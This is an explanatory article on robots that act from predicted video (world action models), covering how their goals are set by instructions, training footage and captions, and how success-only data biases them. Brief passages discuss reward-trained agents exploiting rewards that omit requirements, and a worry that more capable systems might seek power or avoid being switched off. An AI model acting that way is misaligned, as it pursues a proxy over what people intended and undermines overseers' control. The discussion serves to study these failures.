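# Goals, reward hacking and misread instructions in robots that act from predicted video

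## How a robot acts from a predicted video

A robot policy is the program that turns camera images and joint sensor readings, usually together with an instruction in plain words, into motor commands. In some recent policies, a video generator of the kind that makes clips from text prompts takes the current camera image and the instruction and produces a few seconds of footage of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model then works out which actions would lead from one image to a later one, and the robot carries out those actions. Such a policy is a *video policy*, and the part that generates the footage is its *video planner*.

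Using predicted video is appealing largely because the internet has an enormous amount of video of hands, tools and objects in motion, while recordings of robots that include the motor commands are scarce and expensive. The training set of Cosmos 3, a family of video and robot models, contains 348 million videos but only 8 million action samples, according to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*.

Another early motive for using predicted video was to avoid numerical rewards. Training a robot by trial and error requires a reward for each task, and rewards are hard to design and do not carry over well between settings. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward with a sentence describing the task, which a generator turns into a video of the task being done. This leaves open what goal such a robot is pursuing, and what happens when the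 sentence, the video and what the user wants do not match.

Most of the systems described below descend from UniPi, which combined a video planner with a small, separately trained inverse dynamics model. In one simulated test, the robot might be told to put a red block to the right of a cyan one, and it first had to colour a white block by dropping it in the correct bowl. After training on 200,000 example videos, UniPi completed 60.1% of simple placing tasks whose wording was new to it, and 46.1% of new tasks that specified a relation between blocks. The best competing methods, which predicted actions without any video, completed 13.2% and 9.6%.

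### One command, step by step

The robot maker 1X (2026) runs a system of this type on NEO, its humanoid for the home. For example, to give the command "grab chips", one of the tasks in the company's trials, an operator sends the text and a single frame from the robot's camera to a server. The system gets no coordinates or list of steps.

The video planner begins with random noise in the shape of a video and turns it into a clip over a series of small corrections. This is denoising, and the network learns it from real footage. In flow matching, the variant that most recent systems use, training mixes a real clip *x* with random noise *ε*:

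x_s = (1 − s) · ε + s · x

Here *s* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all clip). The network receives the mixture, the value of *s*, the first frame and the text, and learns to output x − ε, the direction that moves the mixture toward the clip. At run time there is no real clip, so the network starts from noise at s = 0, estimates a direction, takes a step, and repeats from the new position.

UniPi used classifier-free guidance, a common technique for adjusting how strongly the instruction influences the clip. At each step, the network makes two estimates, one with the instruction and first frame and one without them. The sampler then takes (1 + ω) times the first estimate minus ω times the second, so a larger ω makes the clip follow the prompt more closely. Because every run starts from new random noise, the same image and words can give different clips.

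The clip must also start from the robot's real surroundings, which ordinary text-to-video models don't need to do. Du and colleagues first tried fixing the opening frame only during sampling, but the later frames drifted from the real scene. Supplying the frame throughout training worked much better. That change alone raised completion of placing tasks from 13.2% to 52.4%. Completion reached 59.1% when they also supplied the observed image at every frame and had the planner generate a sparse clip before filling in the frames between.

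An inverse dynamics model then converts the generated clip into actions. NEO's model takes two frames, eight frames apart, passes them through a depth-estimation network, and outputs the arm and hand motion that would lead from the first to the second. The window slides along the clip until all of it has a matching action sequence. The system averages over overlapping windows and several random starts to smooth the result.

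Generating a video of 5 seconds of motion takes 11 seconds, and extracting the actions from it takes another second, so NEO starts moving based on an image about 12 seconds old. It then executes the sequence without replanning. Engineers call this open-loop control; a closed-loop system would look again and replan as it moved. UniPi also ran open-loop to save computation, and its planner could take a minute to generate a highly realistic video.

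The two halves of 1X's system were trained on very different data, which matters later. The planner is a generative video model with 14 billion parameters, pretrained on web video. After 1X trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human video, it could depict manipulation in general but depicted NEO poorly. Training on another 70 hours of robot data, nearly all of it picking things up and putting them down, fixed that. Video generators follow prompts more closely when trained on detailed captions, so 1X used a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, to expand the short task labels.

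The inverse dynamics model learned from 400 hours of unfiltered robot recordings, including random play and purposeless movements, so it has no set of sensible tasks to default to. It tracks whatever NEO's body does in the clip, which 1X intended so that the model could follow motions anywhere. To choose among versions of the planner, the company ran this model on the generated clips and compared the resulting actions with recorded ones. The aim was to favour clips that yield accurate movements over clips that merely look good. The clips still sometimes show the wrong task, or show a success that the real arm fails to reproduce.

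### The pipeline as a formula

The two stages correspond to two factors of a probability distribution:

p(v, a | o, l) = p(v | o, l) × p(a | o, v)

The bar means "given". The symbol *o* is the current observation, which consists of the camera image and, in many systems, recent images and joint positions. The symbol *l* is the instruction, *v* is the sequence of future frames, and *a* is the action chunk, a short run of motor commands that the robot executes as a block. The left side is the probability of a particular video together with particular actions. On the right, the first factor is the video planner and the second is the inverse dynamics model.

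The second factor on the right leaves out the instruction, *l*. The rules of probability alone would give p(a | o, l, v), so omitting *l* assumes that the clip already shows everything in the instruction that bears on the movement. If the clip shows the wrong object, an inverse dynamics model of this kind has no information from which to correct the error.

Published systems differ on this point. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, drop the instruction when they write out the factorisation. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, keep it, and add the step from the joint distribution to behaviour:

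p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) × p(a | o, l, v) dv

The integral averages over every video the planner could produce, weighting each by its probability. A robot that follows the procedure literally samples one video and acts on it.

The second stage can work well without access to the instruction if its training data are varied enough. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) froze an inverse dynamics model that received only the current observation, the joint state and the future frames, and adapted only the video planner to four new simulated tasks. The average success rate was 84.0%, compared with 47.0% for an inverse model that also received the instruction and the earlier history. The restricted model's success depended on training data that included many alternative action sequences run from the same starting state. When it was trained on successful demonstrations alone, the success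 rate fell to 21.5%.

The same joint distribution also factors in the other order, as p(a | o, l) × p(v | o, l, a). The first factor gives the actions from the image and the instruction, without predicting a video first. The second predicts what the camera will record if the robot takes those actions. This second factor is a forward dynamics model, also called a learned simulator when engineers use it to train or test a policy.

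### Three designs

UniPi and the 1X system keep the planner and the inverse dynamics model separate. According to Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) in *From World Models to World Action Models*, this design lets each part learn from the data that suits it, and lets a person watch the plan as an ordinary video. Its weakness is that mistakes in the video pass directly into the actions.

Most newer systems integrate video prediction and action more tightly, though *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that separate pipelines remain in use. In DreamZero, which Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, video frames and motor commands both start as noise, and one network denoises them together. The team started with Wan2.1, an openly available video generator with 14 billion parameters, and trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings of people steering a robot by remote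 control. They argue that a single network keeps the actions better aligned with the video than two networks joined in sequence.

A plain version of DreamZero was too slow to control a robot in real time, because it needed 5.7 seconds of computation for each action chunk, which covers only 1.6 seconds of motion. Many optimisations cut that to 150 milliseconds, so the robot can replan about seven times a second. After each chunk, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, which stops prediction errors from accumulating across chunks. The fastest version takes one denoising step instead of several. Ye and colleagues made this possible by training it to produce clean actions while the video is still mostly noise, so the robot can act without a finished video prediction.

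Fast-WAM generates no future video when the robot is running. During training, one part of the network learns to predict future frames and another learns to predict actions, while a mask stops the action part from reading the future frames. At run time, the video part processes the current image once, and the action part uses the resulting internal features to choose actions. The whole computation takes 190 milliseconds. The idea is that the network learns useful information about how objects move by training to predict video. Yuan and colleagues found little loss in performance from skipping video generation at run time, which raises the question of what the generated video contributes in systems that do produce it.

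These designs overlap. In *Video Prediction Policy 2* (VPP2), Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) compress the planner so that it produces its clip in one step, which takes about 0.12 seconds. The clip stays in the generator's compressed internal format. The action part reads the planner's internal state without turning it into viewable frames, and takes another 0.1 seconds.

A model that learns to predict future video and robot actions together is usually called a *world action model*, or WAM. Many authors also apply the term to separate planners and inverse dynamics models. Fast-WAM is a WAM in either sense, but it is not strictly a video policy while the robot is moving, because it has no predicted video from which to derive its actions.

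### Other kinds of robot controller

The main competitor is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to actions. Developers train it on recordings of robots at work, usually starting from a vision-language model. The standard point of comparison is π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

A reward-trained agent is one trained to raise a numerical score. In the textbook setting, the agent receives a number after each action, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever increases the total. The term describes a way of training more than a kind of network, so a VLA or a video policy also becomes a reward-trained agent if its developers add this kind of training.

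In a language-planned agent, a language model writes the steps ("open the drawer", "take out the cup") and a separate controller carries out each one. This depends on low-level skills that already work, and errors can compound between the language model and the controller.

Real systems mix these approaches. VPP2, for example, works with a vision-language model that breaks an open-ended request into subtasks and writes a detailed description of each for the video planner. Errors can therefore enter both when the vision-language model rewrites the request and when the planner generates video from the descriptions.

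### The field in late 2026

UniPi had the recipe in 2023, and NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* attributes the delay in its wider use mainly to tools. UniPi's developers had to train a video generator from scratch, which took more computation than most robotics labs had. Their successors can download one. DreamZero, Fast-WAM, VPP2 and the Stanford system of Yu and colleagues all start from Wan, an open family of video models.

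By the autumn of 2026, WAMs were also being developed outside robotics laboratories. Black Forest Labs, a company known for image generators, released *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), a WAM with 7 billion parameters and open weights, in September. Runway released the weights of Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model, in November (*Praxis-1 Is Now Available*, 2026). Partner firms had already run it on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. The Stanford group put the code of its OpenWAM online in June and published the paper in October. A separate project with the same name presented an open toolkit for training WAMs in September (*OpenWAM*, 2026). A WAM also took second place in that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household tasks (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026). On the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120, Praxis-1 succeeds in 46.2% of attempts and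 FLUX 3 Action in 42.9%, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. However, predicting video does not guarantee better results. DreamZero scores 25.7% on the same benchmark, below π0.5. Guo and colleagues trained three models on the same data and tested them on a real two-armed robot without task-specific practice. VPP2 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts, π0.5 in 40.0% and Fast-WAM in 20.5%.

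## What fixes the goal in each kind of robot

People who build robots use the word "objective" for at least four things. When someone asks a robot to pull a tissue from its box, the *intended outcome* is what the person wants: one tissue out, the box still on the table and nothing knocked over. The *training loss* is the number that an optimiser reduced during training. The *condition* is the information that the robot's behaviour depends on at run time, such as the camera image and the words "pull tissue". A *run-time score* is a number that the system calculates for each of several candidate behaviours so that it can carry out the one with the best score.

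Only the intended outcome is about the tissue itself. The other three are proxies for it, and each kind of robot uses them differently.

| | Reward-trained agent | Language-planned agent | Video policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | Engineers try to write it as a reward | The user puts it into words | The user puts it into words |
| Training loss | The negative of expected total reward | Error in predicting text, plus whatever trained the low-level skills | Error in predicting recorded footage and, in a WAM, recorded actions |
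| Condition | Current state, sometimes with a stated goal | Instruction, available skills, steps so far | Camera image and instruction |
| Run-time score | Often none | Probability of the step as text × chance that it will work | None by default |

For a reward-trained agent, Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes the standard problem as

θ* = arg max_θ Σ_t E[ r(s_t, a_t) ]

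Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and r is the reward. Training adjusts θ to maximize the average total reward. The reward function specifies the whole goal, so anything its designers left out is not part of the goal.

A language-planned agent gets its goal as text. In one common method, a language model estimates how probable each available skill is as the next line of a plan, and a separate model estimates the chance that the skill would work from the current state. The robot multiplies the two probabilities and carries out the skill with the highest product. It maximises this product over a short list of skills and only one step ahead.

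A basic video policy maximises nothing while it runs. It samples one clip from the planner's distribution, p(v | o, l), and acts on it. The clip shows a likely trajectory, which is optimal only if the training footage was, although Du and colleagues describe UniPi as implicitly planning and then outputting an optimal trajectory. Their design can also use a run-time score, such as an image classifier or a target image, to bias the sampling. A later section covers the problems with such scores. Like a basic video policy, a VLA maximises nothing while it runs, but it samples actions rather than video.

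### What the training loss measures

In the notation used earlier for flow matching, with a real clip *x*, noise *ε* and a mixture x_s of the two, the loss is

L(θ) = E[ w(s) · ‖ u_θ(x_s, s, o, l) − (x − ε) ‖² ]

The loss is the squared distance between the direction the network outputs, u_θ, and the direction that leads back to the real clip, multiplied by a fixed weight w(s) for each noise level. Ye and colleagues train DreamZero on a loss of this form, with the recorded motor commands alongside the recorded frames.

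No term in the formula measures whether the robot did the task. Suppose the training set includes a clip of a robot dropping a mug. The network lowers its loss by predicting the drop accurately, just as it would for a clip of a clean placement. The loss is lowest when the network produces each kind of clip as often as it occurs in the footage with the given image and caption. Whether the robot succeeded can affect training only through people's choices about which clips to keep and how to caption them.

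### The footage as part of the goal

Bayes' rule shows how much those choices matter. It splits the planner's distribution into two factors:

p(v | o, l) = p(v | o) × p(l | o, v) / p(l | o)

The denominator is the same for every candidate video. A clip that starts from the current camera image also already contains that image, so the relation simplifies to

p(video | image, text) ∝ p(video | image) × p(text | video)

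where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the *prior*: how often footage that began with a scene like this one went on in this way, whatever the caption. The second is the *text likelihood*: how probable it is that a person or program captioning the clip would have written these words. The planner does not compute the two separately. It learns the left side directly, but a network that fits its data well gives the same answers as the product would.

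Here is an invented example. A robot faces a box of tissues, and only two videos are possible. In the training footage, scenes like this one led to someone lifting the whole box 95% of the time and pulling out a tissue 5% of the time. The instruction is "pull tissue". A captioner would write those words for 80% of the clips that show a tissue coming out, and for 20% of the clips that show the box going up, because captions are sloppy. The products are

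- lift the tissue box: 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19
- pull a tissue: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

The right video therefore has a probability of 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%. The words favour it by four to one, but the footage contains nineteen times as much box-lifting. The planner predicts correctly, since a captioned data set with these proportions would contain more box-lifting under that caption.

In this sense the training footage is an unstated part of the goal. Levine's tutorial formalises this with a framework in which a trajectory's probability scales with the exponential of its total reward, and any built-in preference for some actions over others can be moved into the reward without changing the result. In the planner, the logarithm of the prior therefore works like a reward term that nobody wrote. In the example, this term adds 2.9 units in favour of lifting the box, while the instruction adds 1.4 units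 in favour of the tissue.

The robot footage used to train real systems can be very lopsided. 1X's *From Video to Action* (2026) reports that 98.5% of the robot data used to adapt its planner to NEO is pick-and-place, filtered for tabletop work with the hands in view. It also reports that the planner occasionally responds to "pull tissue" with a clip of NEO picking up the box. One would expect this error from such a prior, though 1X did not test the cause. The 98.5% figure excludes the web and human video the planner learned from first, and NEO managed some two-handed tasks that were not in its robot data. Since the box-lifting clips appear only occasionally, the real prior must be milder than the invented one.

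VLAs, where the same split applies with actions in place of video, provide better evidence that a prior can override an instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with the instructions hidden, so it could learn only what people usually do in a given scene. It succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for the same model with instructions. On three of the four task sets in LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, the model without instructions also did nearly as well or slightly better. The fourth set reuses one arrangement of objects for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and success there fell from 97.4% to 9.8% without instructions.

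Their explanation is a bound from information theory:

I(l ; a | o) ≤ H(l | o)

The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is once the scene is known. If every cabinet in the data comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, and the data contain no evidence that the words matter. For the same reason, a high score on a benchmark with one task per scene is weak evidence that the instruction sets the goal. The inequality also holds when the action is replaced by video.

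### Turning up the text

Classifier-free guidance, the sampling technique described earlier, is the usual way to give the words more weight. Denoising moves a noisy clip in the direction in which its log-probability rises fastest, written ∇log p. If the second of the two estimates leaves out only the text, UniPi's weights give

(1 + ω) ∇log p(v | o, l) − ω ∇log p(v | o) = ∇[ log p(v | o) + (1 + ω) log p(l | v) ]

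Guidance raises the text likelihood to the power 1 + ω and leaves the prior unchanged. Setting ω to 1 squares the likelihood. In the tissue example, the products become 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 and 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032, so the probability of the right video rises from 17% to 46%. Setting ω to 2 cubes the likelihood and raises that probability to 77%. UniPi's second estimate omits both the text and the first frame, so its guidance also ties the clip more closely to the robot's surroundings.

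These percentages are approximate even for the invented case, because Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove that neither of two standard samplers produces the distribution with the raised power. They show that guidance behaves more like an alternation between denoising and sharpening. According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), stronger guidance increases fidelity to the condition but often reduces diversity and oversaturates colours. The clips a robot might draw would then show fewer ways of doing the task, and odd colours could make the frames unlike those the inverse dynamics model was trained on. There seems to be no published measurement of how guidance strength changes instruction following in a video policy.

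Training can also strengthen the instruction's influence on the robot's actions. Lian and colleagues add a term that rewards actions that make the instruction easier to guess than it is from the scene alone. This quantity, log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o), is the action version of the ratio that guidance amplifies at run time. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark whose scenes look different from the training data, the method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) splits the network itself into a stage that proposes actions from vision and a stage that narrows them down using the instruction.

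All of these methods amplify a difference that the words already make between clips. If a captioner would write the same sentence for two clips, their text likelihoods are equal, and raising them to any power keeps them equal, so which clip is more probable depends only on the prior.

### What a short instruction leaves open

That is normal for most details of a task. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed people demonstrations of tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. As tasks grew longer, people compressed their instructions more. They relied on the scene to identify objects and described several movements in one phrase, such as "I want the objects sorted by color".

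Xu and Wu broke each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. They then scored how many of these parts an instruction stated, left to be worked out from the scene, or omitted. They tested two VLAs and a small world action model, Cosmos3-Edge, on 120 simulated tasks. The VLAs did fairly well when they had to work out a part from the scene, such as which bin was "the bin on the left". They did much worse when the instruction omitted part of the task or ran several events together, and the world action model showed a similar pattern.

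Even an instruction that fills all three slots leaves out how to do the task, including the speed, the grip force, the arm's path and what must stay undisturbed. In one task from *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personal preferences, the robot must put a white mug on the left plate, preferably picking it up by the handle. One version of the prompt conveys this preference only by mentioning that the mug has just come out of the microwave. The benchmark scores the placement and the grip separately because a robot can place the mug correctly after picking it up the wrong way. In another prompt, the hint about speed is that guests will use the items immediately.

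In a user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the experimenters listed four requirements for a robot carrying a cup of coffee: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics and stay away from people. Hardly anyone who asks for coffee would mention any of them.

A reward-trained agent and a video policy fill such gaps differently. If the reward has no term for electronics, the agent can swing the mug over a laptop without penalty whenever that saves time. A video policy does what people or robots did in similar footage, and people mostly carry full mugs upright and around laptops rather than over them. Learning from video therefore has the advantage that nobody has to list these requirements, but only when the footage resembles the robot's situation. If the robot data came from operators moving empty mugs across bare tables, the policy will by default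 move full mugs as though they were empty.

Some of the missing details also can't be seen in video. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that one can condition a predictor only on what its "cameras" record, never directly on facts about the world. They use "camera" to mean any process that turns the world into training data. A mug that is too hot to touch can look just like a cool one, and two clips of a hand closing on a paper cup may be identical even if one hand squeezes harder. The planner can't specify a force that its frames don't show, so the inverse dynamics model and the motor controllers set it.

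### The assumption of success

People who collect demonstrations usually keep only the successful attempts. A planner trained on these learns p(v | o, l, S = 1), the distribution of videos v given an observation o, an instruction l and success (S = 1). Its predictions are therefore conditioned on success for every instruction, even though the user never states that condition.

Another invented example shows what the clause does. Operators lift a mug by the rim half the time and by the handle half the time. The rim grip works in 50% of attempts and the handle grip in 90%, so the operators succeed 70% of the time. After someone deletes the failures, 64% of the remaining clips show the handle grip. A robot that copies the clips in those proportions will succeed about 76% of the time, more often than the operators did. But all the training clips end with the mug in the air, so nearly all the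 generated clips will too.

The difference between 76% and 100% is luck. Deleting the failures favored the better grip, but it also kept the times when the worse grip happened to hold. Russo (2026) makes this distinction more generally in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. A system that imitates successful attempts can copy the actions, but it cannot re-create the environment's lucky responses. Levine reaches a related result for planning. When outcomes are partly random, conditioning on a good outcome produces optimistic estimates and risky choices, because one very good possible result can outweigh several likely bad ones.

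Learned simulators make this bias easy to measure, because researchers can feed them actions that are known to fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or opening the hand too early, then ran the altered actions to find out which ones failed. On 484 failures from one LIBERO task set, a model fine-tuned on the standard data rated about 80% as successes. Its average ratings for failed and successful actions were almost the same. A different model, fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, was tested in two evaluations on a real arm. In 90% of the failing cases, its predicted images were closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

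*MiraBench* (2026) describes a case in which the instruction specified that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift. The paper attributes this to a success prior learned from mostly successful footage. This is a single case, but it fits the arithmetic above. If almost no training clips show failed lifts, the words would need a very large likelihood ratio to produce one.

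The bias can also run towards failure. On LIBERO's set of longer tasks, the models that Xu and colleagues tested rated almost everything as a failure, including 99% of the attempts that had worked. The bias arises because the predictions barely respond to the actions. A model trained on only one course of action from each starting point can fit its data without learning what a different action would have done. When Xu and colleagues added spoiled demonstrations to the training data, including both those that failed and those that still succeeded, the share of failures rated as successes on the first task set fell from 80% to an average of 38% across four training runs. In the run they report in most detail, the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

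The VLA in *Failing Forward* (2026) instead has one action generator trained on successes and another trained on failures. Guidance steers sampling away from what the failure generator would produce. Sampling therefore takes into account the difference between success and failure, which the ordinary loss leaves out.

### Does a predictor have a goal of its own?

In the cases so far, the goal has come from the instruction, the image, the footage and the captions. Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, go further and conclude that a system trained purely to predict has no goal of its own.

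*Simulators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a language model does not share the goals of the agents it predicts, and extends the argument to predictors of any kind of data. The essay compares a trained predictor to a law of physics, which applies equally to people with opposite aims and to a falling rock. A better predictor need not predict more capable agents either, since it has to predict clumsy ones just as accurately. On this view, a planner that can show a robot filling a drawer can equally show one emptying it, and has no goal of its own that favours either request.

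Hubinger and colleagues state one of the assumptions explicitly, that the predictor must be *myopic*, meaning it makes each output the best available prediction and does not shape early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. DreamZero's training fits this description fairly well. The network predicts each chunk of video from the recorded chunks before it, never from its own earlier output, so it cannot lower its loss by steering events towards predictable outcomes.

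Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version of the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a predictor that estimates the probability of statements in natural language. Its training must be *consequence-invariant*, which means it may use a fixed data set but may not reward, penalise or select the model based on anything that happens after its predictions are deployed. Under further assumptions, they prove that such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through coordinated errors. The intuition is that harmful plans require many errors that fit together, such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and no training signal favours them.

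Neither work claims that this makes it safe to act on the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues warn against using a camera predictor directly for planning, because the plan that looks best on camera may not actually be good. Bengio and colleagues place any agency in separate code around the predictor, and say their guarantees do not cover the safety of agents built that way. A video policy is such an agent, because its surrounding code takes a prediction of a robot doing something and makes a robot do it. Their design also treats what people said as evidence to be explained, whereas a video planner imitates human behaviour directly.

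The main objection is that conditioning a predictor can have the same effect as giving it a goal. Levine shows that one can turn planning into prediction by adding a variable that means "this step was optimal" and asking which trajectories are probable given that every step was. When actions have predictable results, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest reward, so a predictor that correctly identifies it has found the best plan, whether or not anyone describes the predictor as having a goal.

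Russo gives an exact account of how much optimisation is involved when a system imitates only successful attempts. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an action is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π₀ is the demonstrators' behaviour, Q is the chance of success after taking action *a* in state *s*, and V is the average chance of success from that state. Russo proves that this rule finds the largest gain in success rate, to a first approximation, within a limited distance of the demonstrators' behaviour. The success rate never falls if the imitation is exact. In the mug example, the rule gives the improvement from 70% to 76%.

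This kind of optimisation is weak. Under the same formula, an action that the demonstrators never took keeps a probability of zero. One that they took 1% of the time, from a state with a 70% average chance of success, can rise to at most 1.4%, even if it always succeeds. A reward-trained agent that discovered the better mug grip would use it every time and succeed in 90% of attempts. It could also find and exploit a strange action that scored well, whereas a single round of imitation would leave such an action about as rare as it was in the demonstrations.

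Even the modest improvement depends on the data. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) studied a popular variant that labels each attempt with the outcome it reached, then imitates the attempts with the desired label. They found that this does not necessarily improve behaviour, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. Captioning footage after the event closely resembles this variant. A clip captioned "pulls a tissue" shows that someone ended up with a tissue, but not that they used a good method.

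Both sides can be right, because one is describing the trained network and the other the whole robot. The network has no preference between a full drawer and an empty one, and nothing in its loss would give it a reason to resist a new instruction. The robot that runs on it still pursues an outcome, and will pursue the wrong one if the words, captions or footage lead it there. The behaviour of the whole system matters more for misspecified goals in the robots of 2026. The network's lack of a goal is relevant to a different worry, that a more capable system would start to seek power or avoid being switched off for its own ends.

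That reassurance weakens once a robot learns from its own results. Russo shows that repeatedly collecting fresh attempts, keeping the successes and taking a single training step towards them is the same as REINFORCE, a classic method of reward training, except for the size of the step. The small gains then accumulate, and actions that were rare at first can become common. 1X plans to move in this direction, with NEO's own experience driving "exploration, evaluation, and policy refinement". Such training would no longer be consequence-invariant, and whatever the company used to decide which attempts had succeeded would become part of the robot's goal.

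## Whether the predicted video controls the actions

If a video policy pursues the outcome shown in its predicted clip, anyone can learn its goal by watching the clip before the robot moves. 1X's system comes close to this, because the instruction can affect the arm only by changing the clip. Many newer systems also send the instruction directly to the part of the network that outputs motor commands, and several never finish generating a video. In those systems, the robot's actions may differ from any clip a person could watch.

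### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Published systems model the action stage as either p(a | o, v) or p(a | o, l, v). In the second form, the instruction *l* can affect the actions directly as well as through the video. *W2A* (2026), which presents a controller trained to imitate a video model's internal features, uses the second form to describe many existing WAMs. The instruction can also affect the actions directly in Fast-WAM, since its action part receives the encoded instruction alongside the visual features.

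If the action part also receives the instruction directly, the predicted clip and the arm can disagree, and either one can be wrong. Suppose someone asks for the red cup. The clip might show the arm taking the blue cup while the real arm still takes the red one. Or the clip might correctly show the arm taking the red cup while the real arm goes to the left side of the table, because the words "red cup" were always paired with that spot in the training data.

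Ordinary training does not determine which route the network will rely on. The recorded future in each training example is footage of someone carrying out the instruction, so the two sources agree, and the network can often lower its loss by using either. A bound like the one in the previous section limits how much the video can add:

I(v ; a | o, l) ≤ H(a | o, l)

The left side is the information the video adds about the action beyond the scene and the instruction. The right side is how uncertain the action is when the scene and the instruction are known. If demonstrators always do a given task the same way, the right side is close to zero and the video can add almost nothing. We would therefore expect a robot to do familiar tasks about equally well with or without the video.

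The clearest measurement of a direct path from instruction to action comes from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied a VLA called π0.5. Like most of these networks, π0.5 divides its inputs into small units called tokens. The instruction can influence the action tokens directly, or indirectly by changing the image tokens, which then influence the action tokens. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, so that the requested object was no longer where it had been during training, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

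The unmodified robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes and usually went to the old location. When the researchers blocked the path through the image, it never reached the object. When they blocked the direct path instead, it reached the object 64 times, because the direct path had been steering the arm towards the remembered location. In the original scenes, with the object in its usual place, blocking the direct path made almost no difference, and the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes, so testing only familiar scenes would not have revealed the problem.

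π0.5 predicts no video, so this result does not carry over automatically. But a WAM with a direct path has a similar fork, with the tokens for future frames offering another indirect route.

### Success with and without a run-time video

Researchers can test what the video does by removing it. In March 2026, Yuan and colleagues introduced Fast-WAM, which is trained to predict video but doesn't generate it at run time. They compared it with two versions that do, a joint one like DreamZero and a video-first one like UniPi, and with a third that had Fast-WAM's structure but no training in video prediction. They trained all four on 27,500 demonstrations of more than 50 two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, and tested them on the same tasks.

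Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8% of trials without generating any video, compared with 90.6% for the joint version and 91.3% for the video-first version. Without video training, success fell to 83.8%. The pattern was similar on LIBERO, where the four versions scored 97.6%, 98.5%, 98.0% and 93.5%, in the same order. On a real robot folding towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time, far less often than the other three. On these tests, learning to predict video mattered more than generating it at run time.

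The averages hide large differences between the versions on individual tasks. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of trials in clean scenes and 97% in randomised ones, while the two versions with run-time video managed between 50% and 57%. Fast-WAM did worse at placing a stapler on a pad, scoring 77% in clean scenes and 64% in randomised ones, while the other two scored between 81% and 89%. Yuan and colleagues trained each version separately, so these gaps may come partly from chance differences in training. Still, equal averages do not show that the robots behave the same way.

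*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) compared two models that used Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and differed only in the attention mask, the rule that determines which tokens can receive information from which others. Only one version let the action tokens read the tokens for future frames. The table gives success rates in per cent.

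| Test | Actions read the future tokens | Actions do not |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Changed camera, lighting, layout, wording and so on | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| Held-out tasks, no data about them | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| Held-out tasks, video of them without actions | 69.90 | 5.90 |

The first row agrees with the Fast-WAM result, and the bound above gives a reason to expect it. The other rows show what tests on familiar tasks had missed. Part of the gap in the second row comes from rewording the instructions. When only the wording changed, the version with access to the future tokens succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the version without access.

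The last row bears most directly on control. Zhou and colleagues withheld one of LIBERO's four task sets at a time and trained on the other three. They then gave only the video part footage of the withheld tasks, with no record of the motor commands, so the action part was never trained on actions from those tasks. Success reached 69.90% when the action part had access to the future tokens and 5.90% when it did not. Without that access, what the network had learned from the footage was almost useless for controlling the arm.

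### What one pass over noise can carry

The same study also showed that the channel does not need a finished video. Zhou and colleagues took the version that generates video and, without retraining it, stopped running the video part after the first of its ten denoising steps, when the tokens for future frames contain pure random noise. On LIBERO-Spatial, the only task set they tested this way, running one step beat the version without future tokens by 8.2 to 89.8 percentage points across four tests. The remaining nine steps added at most 1.8 points. In one test, running more steps always did at least 1.6 points worse than stopping after the first.

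It may seem odd that noise could help, but the network processes the noise together with the current image and the instruction. In the flow-matching notation used earlier, the mixture x_s at s = 0 is just the noise ε, and the network has to output x − ε without having seen any of the clip *x*. Because ε is known and independent of *x*, the output with the lowest expected loss is

u(ε, 0, o, l) = E[ x | o, l ] − ε

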